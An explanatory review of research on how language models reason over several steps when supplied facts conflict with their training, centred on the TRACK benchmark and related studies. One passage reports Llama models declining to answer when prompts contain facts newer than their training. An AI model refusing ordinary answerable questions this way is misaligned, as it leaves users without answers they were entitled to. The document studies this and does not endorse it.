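# How language models reason in several steps when supplied facts conflict with their training

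## What it means for a supplied fact to conflict with a model's training

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network predicts the next word well, and many facts about the world end up encoded in those weights. The facts a model can recall without being given them in the prompt are its parametric knowledge. This knowledge stops growing when training stops, so users often supply newer facts afterwards. A fact supplied this way, called an injected fact, may only add to what the model has learned. If it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the result is a knowledge conflict.

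Most research on these conflicts has used questions that take only one fact to answer. Many practical questions require several facts, used one after another, and a model that repeats a supplied fact correctly may still fail to reason from it.

### One question, three lookups

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose a model's training ended while Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom. A user tells it that Keir Starmer now holds the office and asks where the prime minister's spouse was born. The answer takes three hops, where each hop is one fact lookup in a chain.

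| Hop | From training alone | With the injected fact | Where the new answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer | the user |
| Who is that person's spouse? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer | the model's memory |
| Where was she born? | Hubli, India | London | the model's memory |

Starmer and his wife are bridge entities here because the question doesn't name them and each is the answer to one hop and the subject of the next.

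The example needs a date. Keir Starmer took office in July 2024. On 20 July 2026, in *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (Starmer, 2026), he resigned and wished his successor, Andy Burnham, well. Burnham took over the same day, according to *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister* (Scripps News, 2026). The "update" is therefore out of date, and a model that learned it in training would now need another. Feng and colleagues include a date in each question of this kind ("By Sep. 2025"), so the right answer stays the same.

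The user has supplied one fact out of three. To get from there to London, the model must set aside Sunak but still use the rest of what it learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, call these two demands contextual override and selective retrieval. Their example is the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France while still recalling that the tower is in Paris. A model that ignores the user's premise answers "Hubli", while one that relies too heavily on the prompt fails to recall the facts that the prompt leaves out.

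A model can also fail because it lacks another fact the question requires. If it never learned whom Starmer married, it cannot finish the chain however well it handles the conflict. To distinguish this kind of failure from a failure to override what the model learned in training, an experiment has to test each hop separately, as Feng and colleagues do in their TRACK benchmark.

How the model works through the hops matters too. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it writes out the steps before answering, for example that the prime minister is Starmer, his wife is Victoria Starmer, and her birthplace is London. The model uses each line it has written to produce the next, so the second hop can start from a written name. In latent reasoning, the model answers straight away and has to combine the facts internally.

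### Ways of supplying the fact

In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question, so it can use only its parametric knowledge. Experimenters use this setting to find out what a model has learned in training, and as a baseline that any method of supplying facts should beat.

In-context injection puts the new facts in the prompt, usually just before the question. The weights don't change, so they still encode the old facts, which conflict with the new ones every time.

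Retrieval keeps the new facts in an outside store, and a search component fetches those that match the question or a sub-question and adds them to the prompt. The search can miss a relevant fact because the query and the fact may not look alike, as with a query about the birthplace of a prime minister's spouse and a note saying that Starmer has taken office.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on text that states the new facts. The prompt then does not have to mention them, but the extra training can unintentionally change other knowledge.

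Weight editing changes a few weight matrices so that the model completes "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer". The aim is to replace one stored fact without changing the others. Answers that depend on the replaced fact may or may not change with it.

### When a disagreement is a real conflict

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on conflicts in code generation, splits a prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*. It defines the model's parametric knowledge as its response to the query alone, *M*(*q*). A conflict exists when the context contradicts that response. The paper then classifies the model's response to the context and query together as parametric, conflicting (following the context), or something else.

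The definition is easy to apply because it only requires asking the model the question with and without the context. But it is coarse, because a model usually gives some answer whether or not it has learned one. At least three situations can produce *M*(*q*), and studies often don't distinguish them.

A supplied fact may contradict a belief the model holds confidently, where "belief" means only an answer the model gives consistently. For example, a prompt may state that the capital of Poland is London, when the training text will have repeated many times that it is Warsaw. The model's belief may also be outdated, as when it names Sunak as the UK's prime minister. An outdated belief can be just as firm, but it can also be unsettled, because text from different years names different prime ministers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*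 (2026), a keynote paper, treats such disagreement within the model's memory as separate from a conflict between memory and context. It expects this disagreement on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and measures it by how widely the model's answers vary in meaning. Finally, the model may have no belief, as when it guesses the author of an obscure book. If it then adopts a supplied fact, it hasn't overridden a belief.

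The last case is common enough to distort results. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on six kinds of fact, after first checking what each could recall without a conflict. The GPT-2 models, and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors. When the prompt named a different author, these models almost never answered with the real one. They appeared to be following the prompt, but largely they didn't know the real author. For capitals and official languages, models above roughly a billion parameters recalled at least 85%, so the supplied facts did conflict with what these models had learned.

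Some experimenters check whether a model holds a stable belief that a supplied fact could contradict. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discarded questions to which a model answered "unknown". They then showed each model its own earlier explanation as evidence and dropped the question if the answer changed. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted something as a belief only if the model gave the same answer under several phrasings and rejected the alternative.

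Feng and colleagues use a looser test. They sample ten answers per fact and call the fact known if the correct answer is the most frequent one. They label all other facts "unknown", whether the model's belief is outdated, mistaken or missing. Their confidence score does not distinguish these cases either, because it records only the share of correct answers. Ten wrong replies of "Sunak" and ten different wrong guesses would both score zero. They interpret the many scores near zero as showing that models are clearly aware of what they do not know, but the score does not seem to support that conclusion.

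### True updates and counterfactual facts

Experiments also differ in whether the supplied fact is true. Some use a true update, which corrects the model. In an example from *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024), a model answers "malaria" when asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, then receives a biographical passage in which the disease is cholera. Other experiments use a counterfactual fact, which is false and serves only as a test. Xie and colleagues gave models a fluent paragraph that described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France.

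Counterfactual facts give better control than true updates. If a model answers "Néma", the answer came from the prompt, because no sensible training text would give that answer. With a true update, the answer may come from training. A model trained in 2025 may name Starmer without being given the update, so the experimenter has to test each model closed-book first, including each new generation.

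It is hard to say what a model should do with a false statement. A model that resists the Néma paragraph fails a test of context use, but resisting would be the right response if the paragraph were planted misinformation. Multi-step reasoning adds another problem, because a false premise does not always determine what follows from it. If Paris were in Spain, for example, it is unclear whether Parisians would speak Spanish. Feng and colleagues also object that counterfactual facts do not reflect how knowledge really changes, and that test sets built from them can contain unintended errors. Counterfactual facts are therefore better for tracing where an answer came from, while true updates are better for estimating how a system will perform in use.

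### What models do with a single contradicted fact

When a single supplied fact conflicts with a model's training, the model usually adopts the supplied fact, provided that the text is coherent. Xie and colleagues found that models often kept their own answer when the researchers only swapped one name for another in an existing passage. For example, they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence that still mentioned the USA and the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. When they instead had a model write a new passage supporting the false answer, models mostly accepted it.

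The memorization ratio is *f*ₘ / (*f*ₘ + *f*꜀), where *f*ₘ counts replies that keep the remembered answer and *f*꜀ counts those that take the supplied one. On questions about single facts, when two passages contradicted the remembered answer and none supported it, the ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions). With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4%.

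Kortukov and colleagues found similar results with real documents. They took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and supplied passages containing the right answer. Averaged over six question sets, Llama 2 7B kept its old answer 1.6% of the time and Mixtral 8x7B 2.2%. Both models switched to the correct answer in about 77% of cases. In about 21%, they failed to take the correct answer from the passage and gave a different wrong one.

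These are old models, but later studies found the same pattern. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, report that six small open models almost always followed a coherent false paragraph over their training. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a bare false sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), all 31 of their models adopted the false claim more often, by between 1 and 57 percentage points.

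In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, to five larger and more recent models. Before each question, the model saw one false sentence of the form "The director of X is Y". In a second version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that contradicted its answer.

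| Model | Followed the sentence when it came first | Followed it after giving its own answer | The same, for the best-known third of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

The first column overstates how often the supplied sentence overrode a model's existing belief, because Jeripity Venkata did not exclude questions on which the models had no settled belief. Without any context, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. But Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the single sentence 98.7% of the time even for the best-known subjects, where ignorance is unlikely to explain the result.

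Whether a model adopts a supplied fact also depends on how the question is phrased and, just as much, on the instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points (their abstract says 80). On 100 of Jeripity Venkata's questions, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time when the prompt restricted them to the document. When the prompt asked for their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5 but only to 71% for DeepSeek V3.

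Sun and colleagues' results are the best reason not to consider the single-fact problem solved. Conflict did little harm when a model only had to copy a sentence from a passage. But when the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had to work out an answer from the passage alone, explain it and choose among four options, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its training than with one that agreed. When told to rely on its training instead, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. The materials differ too much from Jeripity Venkata's for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that near-perfect adoption of supplied facts is limited to tasks where copying is enough.

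A model cannot answer the question about the prime minister's spouse by copying alone. In the single-fact tests, the supplied text states the answer or directly supports it, but the news that Starmer has taken office does not mention London. Feng and colleagues reserve the term "knowledge propagation" for this harder use, in which the injected fact serves as a premise for further steps. The instruction to use only the document, which works so well for single facts, does not help here, because a model that obeyed it would accept Starmer as prime minister but could not find out whom he married.

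## Four ways of supplying updated facts, compared with supplying none

Feng and colleagues presented TRACK (Testing Reasoning Amid Conflicting Knowledge), a set of 1,500 multi-step questions, at a conference in March 2026. The set is meant for comparing different ways of supplying new facts, both with each other and with supplying none.

Feng and colleagues ran it on eight models, all small or mid-sized and at least a generation old by late 2026. Six have open weights: Llama-3.2 with 1, 3 and 11 billion parameters (training data up to December 2023), and Qwen-3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion (up to September 2024). The other two are OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, both April 2025 versions with training data up to June 2024.

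### Finding out what each model lacks

The test has two stages. In the first, the researchers split each question into the single facts its answer depends on and run the ten-answer check described earlier on each fact. GPT-5-mini judges which answers are right.

A fact counts as known if the model gives the right answer at least as often as any single wrong one. This rule is lenient because it groups all wordings of the right answer but counts each wording of a wrong answer separately. For example, a fact counts as known if the model gives the right answer three times and seven different wrong answers once each.

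In the second stage, the model answers the full question twice, once closed-book and once with new facts. The researchers supply only the facts that the model failed on, so a weak model gets more help than a strong one on the same question. They keep questions where the model failed on no facts, so that every model faces the same test.

### The questions

TRACK has 500 questions of each of three kinds.

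| Set | Source | Example of a required fact | Facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Chains of 2 to 6 hops from Wikidata, a public database, as of September 2025 | whom a person is married to | 4.0 |
| Code | BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that need outside libraries | the current function for joining two data tables | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | PRM800K, a set of problems with step-by-step solutions | the third side of a right triangle with hypotenuse 5 and leg 3 | 5.2 |

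For the Wikidata questions, a script picks a chain in which no entity appears twice and nests the relations into one sentence. The code questions name the library versions because a function that worked in an older version may have been removed from the current one. For mathematics, a language model rewrites the steps of the published solution as separate statements.

Some of the supplied facts contain the final answer, although Feng and colleagues describe each one as intermediate knowledge from which the model must reason further. The last fact in a Wikidata chain contains the answer, and the last step of a mathematical solution can too. If the model lacks that fact, the prompt includes the answer, but the model still has to work out which sentence it needs.

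Some of the facts are also unnecessary for the solution. In a sample of 50 items per set, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated about 94% of the items factually correct and 88% necessary.

### The scores

Answer Pass is the share of questions with a correct final answer. Full Knowledge Entailment is the share of questions for which the model's written reasoning includes or implies every required fact, including those it had already learned in training. Holistic Pass is the share that meets both conditions.

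The stricter score, Holistic Pass, is meant to exclude answers that are right by luck. A model that still names Sunak as prime minister would give the right birthplace if Sunak's wife and Starmer's wife had been born in the same city. Many Wikidata answers are also easy to guess, since a chain may end in an official language or a country of citizenship. When given no new facts, GPT-4.1-mini gave the correct final answer to 49.8% of the Wikidata questions, but its Holistic Pass score was only 22.9%.

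However, a model can lose the Holistic Pass point by leaving out a step it treats as obvious, or by solving a mathematical problem another way. GPT-5-mini makes nearly all of these judgements. It also judges whether the code would pass its tests, because the researchers had trouble building some of the environments needed to run them.

Unless noted otherwise, scores below are Holistic Pass percentages with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals are about as wide as 500 pass-or-fail results would produce, so they seem to account for chance in which questions the test contains, but not for variation between training runs or prompt wordings. Differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful, because a few published Holistic Pass scores are slightly higher than the matching Full Knowledge Entailment scores, which is impossible under the definitions.

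### The methods

The simplest method adds the missing facts to the prompt after the question. The prompt also includes instructions for the model to update its knowledge and use these facts where they conflict with what it knows, along with a worked example showing how. In early trials, Feng and colleagues had found that the facts worked better after the question than before it. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, as in the closed-book test.

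A variant uses the same prompt but lets the model think for longer before it replies. The Qwen-3 models have a setting for this, but GPT-4.1-mini does not, so the researchers use o4-mini instead. They chose it because the two models have the same training cutoff and gave similar results in the first stage. They also guess that the two have similar architectures.

The fine-tuning method is LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices alongside them. The fine-tuned model then gets the closed-book prompt. Training is light, with rank-16 matrices (the rank sets how much they can change) attached only to the attention layers, and four passes over the facts. When each question comes with only its own missing facts, the model trains on just a handful of sentences, four times each.

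The retrieval method, MeLLo, splits the question into sub-questions and looks up a fact for each. TRACK does not test weight editing.

### Wikidata questions: a large gain or none

| Model | No new facts | Appended | Appended, longer thinking | Fine-tuning | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 1.1 ± 0.9 | – | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 7.3 ± 2.1 | – | 7.4 ± 2.2 | 7.3 ± 2.3 |
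| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 ± 2.9 | 13.1 ± 2.9 | – | 12.7 ± 2.9 | 11.0 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 ± 1.7 | 83.6 ± 3.2 | 6.4 ± 2.2 | 4.8 ± 1.8 | 5.5 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 ± 2.3 | 80.5 ± 3.5 | 46.9 ± 4.3 | 9.0 ± 2.4 | 7.9 ± 2.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 ± 2.5 | 77.7 ± 3.7 | 73.6 ± 3.8 | 10.4 ± 2.6 | 10.6 ± 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 ± 3.7 | 70.8 ± 4.0 | 79.6 ± 3.4 (o4-mini) | – | – |

Appending the facts works very well for the Qwen-3 models and GPT-4.1-mini. The smallest Qwen-3 model rises from 4.5% to 83.6%, ahead of GPT-4.1-mini. This is probably because the small model knew so little that its prompts contained nearly the whole chain, while GPT-4.1-mini had to combine supplied facts with remembered ones. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation. The gap also reflects how the models write out their reasoning. When only final answers are scored, all four models get between 90.9% and 94.1%,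 and the intervals overlap.

The Llama-3.2 models gain nothing measurable, which is hard to explain because models of this size usually adopt a single supplied fact. Llama models may decline to answer when the prompt contains facts newer than their training. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that the related Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer 72.5% of the time with MeLLo and similar retrieval methods, even when it had the relevant facts. But in TRACK, frequent refusals should have lowered the 11B model's share of correct final answers, and that share stayed level (32.6% without the facts, 34.0% with them). A general inability to use facts in a prompt doesn't explain the result either, because Llama-3.1 8B answered 63.3% of Zheng and colleagues' questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts.

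It's also possible that the Llama-3.2 models received the facts but didn't use them, or that a fault in assembling the prompts kept the facts from reaching them. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct. Until someone reruns this part of the test, the Llama result is weak evidence about how models handle conflicts.

The two smaller Qwen-3 models did worse with longer thinking than with plain appending. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because if a model reasons in the thinking phase and then gives a short reply, the judge may not find every fact in the reply. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 1.7B model's share of correct final answers also fell, from 90.9% to 51.2%. One guess is that the model's reasoning led it to reject the supplied facts, and another is that it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

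Fine-tuning barely changed any model's results. The share of responses that contained every required fact did not rise measurably either, so the new facts mostly did not appear in the reasoning. The training was light, and the models may not have learned the facts. But even a model that learns the facts through fine-tuning may be unable to combine them. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-J, a model from 2021, could recall 47.6% of the changed facts after LoRA training but answered only 9.8% of the multi-hop questions that depended on them. Heavier fine-tuning works better, as a later section describes.

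### Code and mathematics: small gains

| Model | Code, no new facts | Code, appended | Mathematics, no new facts | Mathematics, appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 5.7 ± 2.1 | 4.1 ± 1.7 | 20.0 ± 3.4 | 22.5 ± 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 15.3 ± 3.1 | 16.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.1 | 40.4 ± 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 18.7 ± 3.3 | 18.1 ± 3.3 | 34.8 ± 4.0 | 33.4 ± 4.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.4 ± 3.2 | 18.3 ± 3.3 | 48.3 ± 4.3 | 49.2 ± 4.0 |
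| Qwen-3 4B | 24.7 ± 3.7 | 28.2 ± 3.8 | 63.0 ± 4.2 | 62.3 ± 4.1 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 27.2 ± 3.8 | 27.8 ± 3.8 | 68.8 ± 4.0 | 70.7 ± 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.9 ± 4.1 | 36.8 ± 4.2 | 79.3 ± 3.5 | 86.4 ± 3.0 |

In these two sets, GPT-4.1-mini's gain in mathematics is the only change from appending the updated facts that is larger than the intervals. o4-mini, with longer thinking, scored about the same in mathematics (87.2 ± 2.8).

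The gains are small partly because the models often already knew the facts they needed. GPT-4.1-mini lacked at least one fact in only 119 of the 500 code questions and 221 of the 500 mathematics questions. Counting only these questions changes its mathematics result quite a lot, although Feng and colleagues, who also report these scores, conclude that leaving out the others changes nothing important. Its mathematics score rises from 69.3 ± 6.1 to 86.4 ± 4.5 when it gets the missing steps, a gain of 17 points instead of 7. In code the gain is 5 points, well within intervals of more than 8 points either way.

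This explains little of the smaller models' results. Qwen-3 8B lacked a fact in 284 of the mathematics questions, where it scored 59.0% without the facts and 60.2% with them. A list of solution steps may help only a model that can work out where each step fits. In code, knowing the right function is also only a small part of writing a working program, so a model can use every supplied function correctly and still fail.

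The code results also probably count some facts as missing that the models had. Qwen-3 4B was recorded as lacking a fact in 452 code questions, but the smaller 1.7B model in only 262, and the larger model is unlikely to have so much less knowledge of Python. The first stage marks a function call wrong if the model adds an optional setting that changes what the call does, so the test may partly measure coding style.

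### Pooling the facts of many questions

In practice, a list of updates would serve many users and many questions. To imitate this, Feng and colleagues pooled the missing facts of 10, 100 or all 500 questions in a set and supplied the pool with each question. Their project page describes these numbers as counts of facts, but in the paper they are counts of questions. Wikidata facts average about 12 tokens, and each question has about four, so the largest pool could reach 2,000 facts and 25,000 tokens for a model that knew none of them.

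These are the Wikidata scores:

| Model and method | No new facts | Facts for 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, appended | 4.5 ± 1.7 | 83.6 ± 3.2 | 59.3 ± 4.1 | 46.7 ± 4.3 | 22.2 ± 3.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B, appended | 7.7 ± 2.3 | 80.5 ± 3.5 | 75.5 ± 3.7 | 67.0 ± 4.0 | 58.8 ± 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B, appended | 10.3 ± 2.5 | 77.7 ± 3.7 | 62.3 ± 4.1 | 57.0 ± 4.4 | 51.5 ± 4.1 |
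| Qwen-3 8B, appended, longer thinking | 10.3 ± 2.5 | 73.6 ± 3.8 | 45.6 ± 4.2 | 24.9 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, appended | 22.9 ± 3.7 | 70.8 ± 4.0 | 69.8 ± 4.0 | 71.4 ± 4.0 | 70.8 ± 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2 11B, appended | 12.5 ± 2.9 | 13.1 ± 2.9 | 12.2 ± 2.8 | 12.3 ± 2.7 | 14.2 ± 3.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, MeLLo | 7.7 ± 2.3 | 7.9 ± 2.3 | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 17.4 ± 3.2 | 26.6 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B, MeLLo | 10.3 ± 2.5 | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 11.5 ± 2.7 | 24.7 ± 3.7 | 24.7 ± 3.7 |

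The Qwen-3 models do worse as more irrelevant facts surround the ones they need, while GPT-4.1-mini's performance doesn't change and o4-mini's drops only slightly, from 79.6% to 78.2%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, the part of the network that picks out relevant text, has difficulty finding the right facts in a long list. This is plausible, but they did not measure attention. A model could equally find the right fact for the first hop and then switch to the wrong chain of facts, since the pool contains many sentences with the same form.

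They also conclude that longer reasoning helps models cope with irrelevant facts. Only o4-mini's results support this. Qwen-3 8B lost its entire gain with longer thinking, falling from 73.6% to 11.2%, and dropped much less without it.

MeLLo's rise on the two larger Qwen-3 models is odd because the store for a single question already contains every fact the model lacks, and pooling adds only facts for other questions. A good search component might explain a steady score, but not one that more than triples. The paper doesn't explain the increase, and it can't be explained from the scores alone. On the Llama models, MeLLo's scores stay flat.

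The 11B Llama model's row is also strange because its scores hardly differ from the score with no facts. Thousands of tokens of irrelevant facts should affect a model that processes them, if only by distracting it. This fits the suspicion that the facts had no effect on the Llama models for some technical reason, but does not prove it.

Pooling made little difference to appended facts in code and mathematics, as one would expect where the facts had barely helped to begin with.

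### Can supplying facts do harm?

Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that supplying updated facts "can worsen performance compared to providing no updated facts". This claim needs some qualification.

With each question's own facts, there are 69 comparisons between a method and the closed-book score, counting every model and all three sets. In nine, the method is better by more than the two intervals together allow. In 54 the intervals overlap. That leaves six clear drops:

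| Method | Set | Model | No new facts | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | Code | Llama-3.2 11B | 18.7 ± 3.3 | 9.4 ± 2.6 |
| MeLLo | Mathematics | Llama-3.2 11B | 34.8 ± 4.0 | 20.3 ± 3.3 |
| MeLLo | Mathematics | Qwen-3 1.7B | 48.3 ± 4.3 | 27.8 ± 3.8 |
| MeLLo | Mathematics | Qwen-3 8B | 68.8 ± 4.0 | 49.5 ± 4.3 |
| Appended, longer thinking | Mathematics | Qwen-3 1.7B | 48.3 ± 4.3 | 7.1 ± 2.3 |
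| Appended, longer thinking | Mathematics | Qwen-3 4B | 63.0 ± 4.2 | 36.5 ± 4.1 |

The same six remain if we count only questions where the model lacked a fact. Requiring non-overlapping intervals is a strict standard, so a test that compared the two answers to each question might also find a few smaller drops.

None of the six shows that the facts themselves lowered performance. MeLLo supplies facts, but it also makes the model break the question into sub-questions. It was designed for chains of facts about people and places, and a mathematical problem may not split up that way. Separating the two effects would require running MeLLo with an empty store. The longer-thinking scores have the same weakness, because the closed-book models they are compared with did not think for longer.

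In the cases with longer thinking, Qwen-3 1.7B's share of correct final answers in mathematics rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. The 4B model's share rose from 74.1% to 87.5%, but for both models, the share of replies that contained every step of the published solution fell.

Plain appending changes the least besides the facts, and it never produced a clear drop below the closed-book score at any pool size. Fine-tuning produced no clear drop with single questions. With pooled facts, it sometimes sharply lowered the Qwen-3 models' scores. The 4B model scored 0.0% on Wikidata with the facts of either 100 or 500 questions. The 8B model rose to 19.0% at 100 questions, then fell to 4.1% at 500. These swings look more like unstable training than a conflict between old and new knowledge, but the paper does not examine them.

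According to the abstract, performance degrades further as more facts are provided. For appended facts on Wikidata, this is true only when a longer list is compared with a shorter one, not when it is compared with supplying no facts. Qwen-3 1.7B still scored 22.2% with the largest pool, about five times its closed-book score.

### How much of this is conflict

TRACK treats every fact the model lacks as a knowledge conflict once the researchers supply it, although its first stage does not check whether the model holds an outdated belief or none at all. The prompt for the Wikidata facts even tells the model to make an educated guess and always name something. *MIRAGE* (2026), a later framework for multi-hop questions, distinguishes the two cases. It uses "knowledge injection" to mean supplying either updated or entirely new facts, and treats editing existing facts as a narrower task.

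Most of the missing Wikidata facts were probably new to the models. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of them date from after the models' training. Some must, such as facts about who chairs a company or coaches a team. But most of the relations in their question templates rarely or never change, such as where someone died, or who wrote a book and in which language. Qwen-3 1.7B lacked at least one fact in 498 of 500 questions. It is more likely that a model of that size had never learned much about these people and places than that facts had changed since its training in nearly every question.

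The word fits even less well in mathematics. A model that fails to work out the third side of a triangle has miscalculated, and may have no belief about the side's length for the supplied step to contradict.

So the large gains on Wikidata mainly show that some models can chain several supplied facts together. They are weaker evidence that a model can drop a fact firmly learned in training and reason from the replacement.

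### The same comparison elsewhere, and on newer models

Zheng and colleagues compared similar methods using invented future events, so the supplied facts contradicted little that the models had learned in training. The events, set in 2030 to 2035, included elections, tournaments and a Typhoon Kael that strikes Japan. The researchers checked them for consistency, then supplied 542 facts to three small open models (Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-3 7B and Gemma-3 4B) and asked 1,314 questions. Some questions took one hop, some took several, and some asked about an event's likely consequences.

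Putting the facts in the prompt again worked best among the existing methods, with average accuracies between 53.7% and 63.3% depending on the model. MeLLo and similar retrieval methods averaged 17.1%, and standard fine-tuning, including LoRA, averaged 12.0%. The ranking is much the same when there is hardly any conflict, so conflict is probably not the main reason retrieval and light fine-tuning do badly in TRACK. Zheng and colleagues partly blame searches that fail to find the relevant facts. They also found that accuracy fell as the number of supplied facts grew from 20 to 1,536.

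The nearest evidence on newer models is from October 2026. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts, first closed-book and then with web search. All the models used a high level of reasoning effort. The scores are the percentage of correct final answers:

| Model | Closed-book | With search |
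|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |

Search improved every model's overall score. The stronger models generally gained the most, although with only 144 questions, a gain as small as Qwen3-8B's could be chance. In TRACK, appending facts raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers on Wikidata from 26.8% to 91.6%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a short list of the right facts is much easier to use than a page of search results.

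Hu and colleagues traced the errors made by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More of the errors came from following a conflicting document after retrieving the ones needed than from failing to find those documents.

A controlled version of the test is relevant to TRACK's pooling results. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the right documents. Adding outdated documents lowered this to 64.6%, and their number made no significant difference. A mix of outdated documents and ones that answered a slightly different question lowered it to 55.6%. When the researchers also added fabricated and falsely re-dated documents and hid all the web addresses, accuracy fell to 34.0%, with about the same amount of text in the prompt.

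For this model, the kind of distracting material mattered far more than the amount. The irrelevant facts in TRACK's pools are fairly mild distractors because they are true and mostly about other people and things. GPT-4.1-mini's steady 70.8% is not evidence that it would cope as well with a list containing two versions of the same fact.

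## One changed premise in the prompt, the other facts from memory

TRACK's prompts contained every fact a model lacked. Yamin and colleagues changed only one premise and left the model to recall everything else. For example, they asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. This requires selective override, in which the model sets aside a remembered fact only where the premise affects it.

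A model can get this wrong in two ways. It can ignore the premise and answer "France", which Yamin and colleagues call context-ignoring. It can also follow the prompt too closely, which they call context-overfitting. An example would be a model that is told Kyoto is in Brazil and then places the Eiffel Tower there too.

The Eiffel Tower question is only their illustration. They tested commercial models on yes-or-no questions about causes, and used chains of factual lookups only with a small model they trained themselves.

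### Four kinds of premise

Each prompt asks the model to assume that one event causes another, and then asks whether some event "logically" causes a further one. The premise can relate to the model's knowledge in four ways:

| The premise | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? |
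| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? |
| Is irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? |

The researchers generated the events by repeatedly asking a language model for something that the previous event would cause. For a contradicting link, they asked for the opposite of the normal effect, giving the example of cancer leading to a longer life. They mention no human check of the resulting chains.

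An early version of the study, *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025), gives approximate scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Guessing would score 50%.

| The premise | GPT-4o with chain-of-thought | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces | above 95% | near 100% |
| Adds | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts | near 50% | 75% |
| Is irrelevant | 75% | 90% |

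The fine-tuned model had trained on 160 questions of this kind with written-out explanations, in three passes. Without chain-of-thought or fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored about 85% with reinforcing premises and 65% with irrelevant ones. These scores aren't quite comparable with those from the other setups, because only the prompt for direct answers invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context.

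The revised version of February 2026 adds GPT-5 (Thinking), a reasoning model from August 2025. In that version, accuracy was 90% or more when the premise reinforced the model's knowledge and near the 50% chance level when the premise contradicted it. When the premise added to the model's knowledge, models without fine-tuning scored about 60% to 75%. Accuracy differs between the two versions, but contradiction is the hardest case in both.

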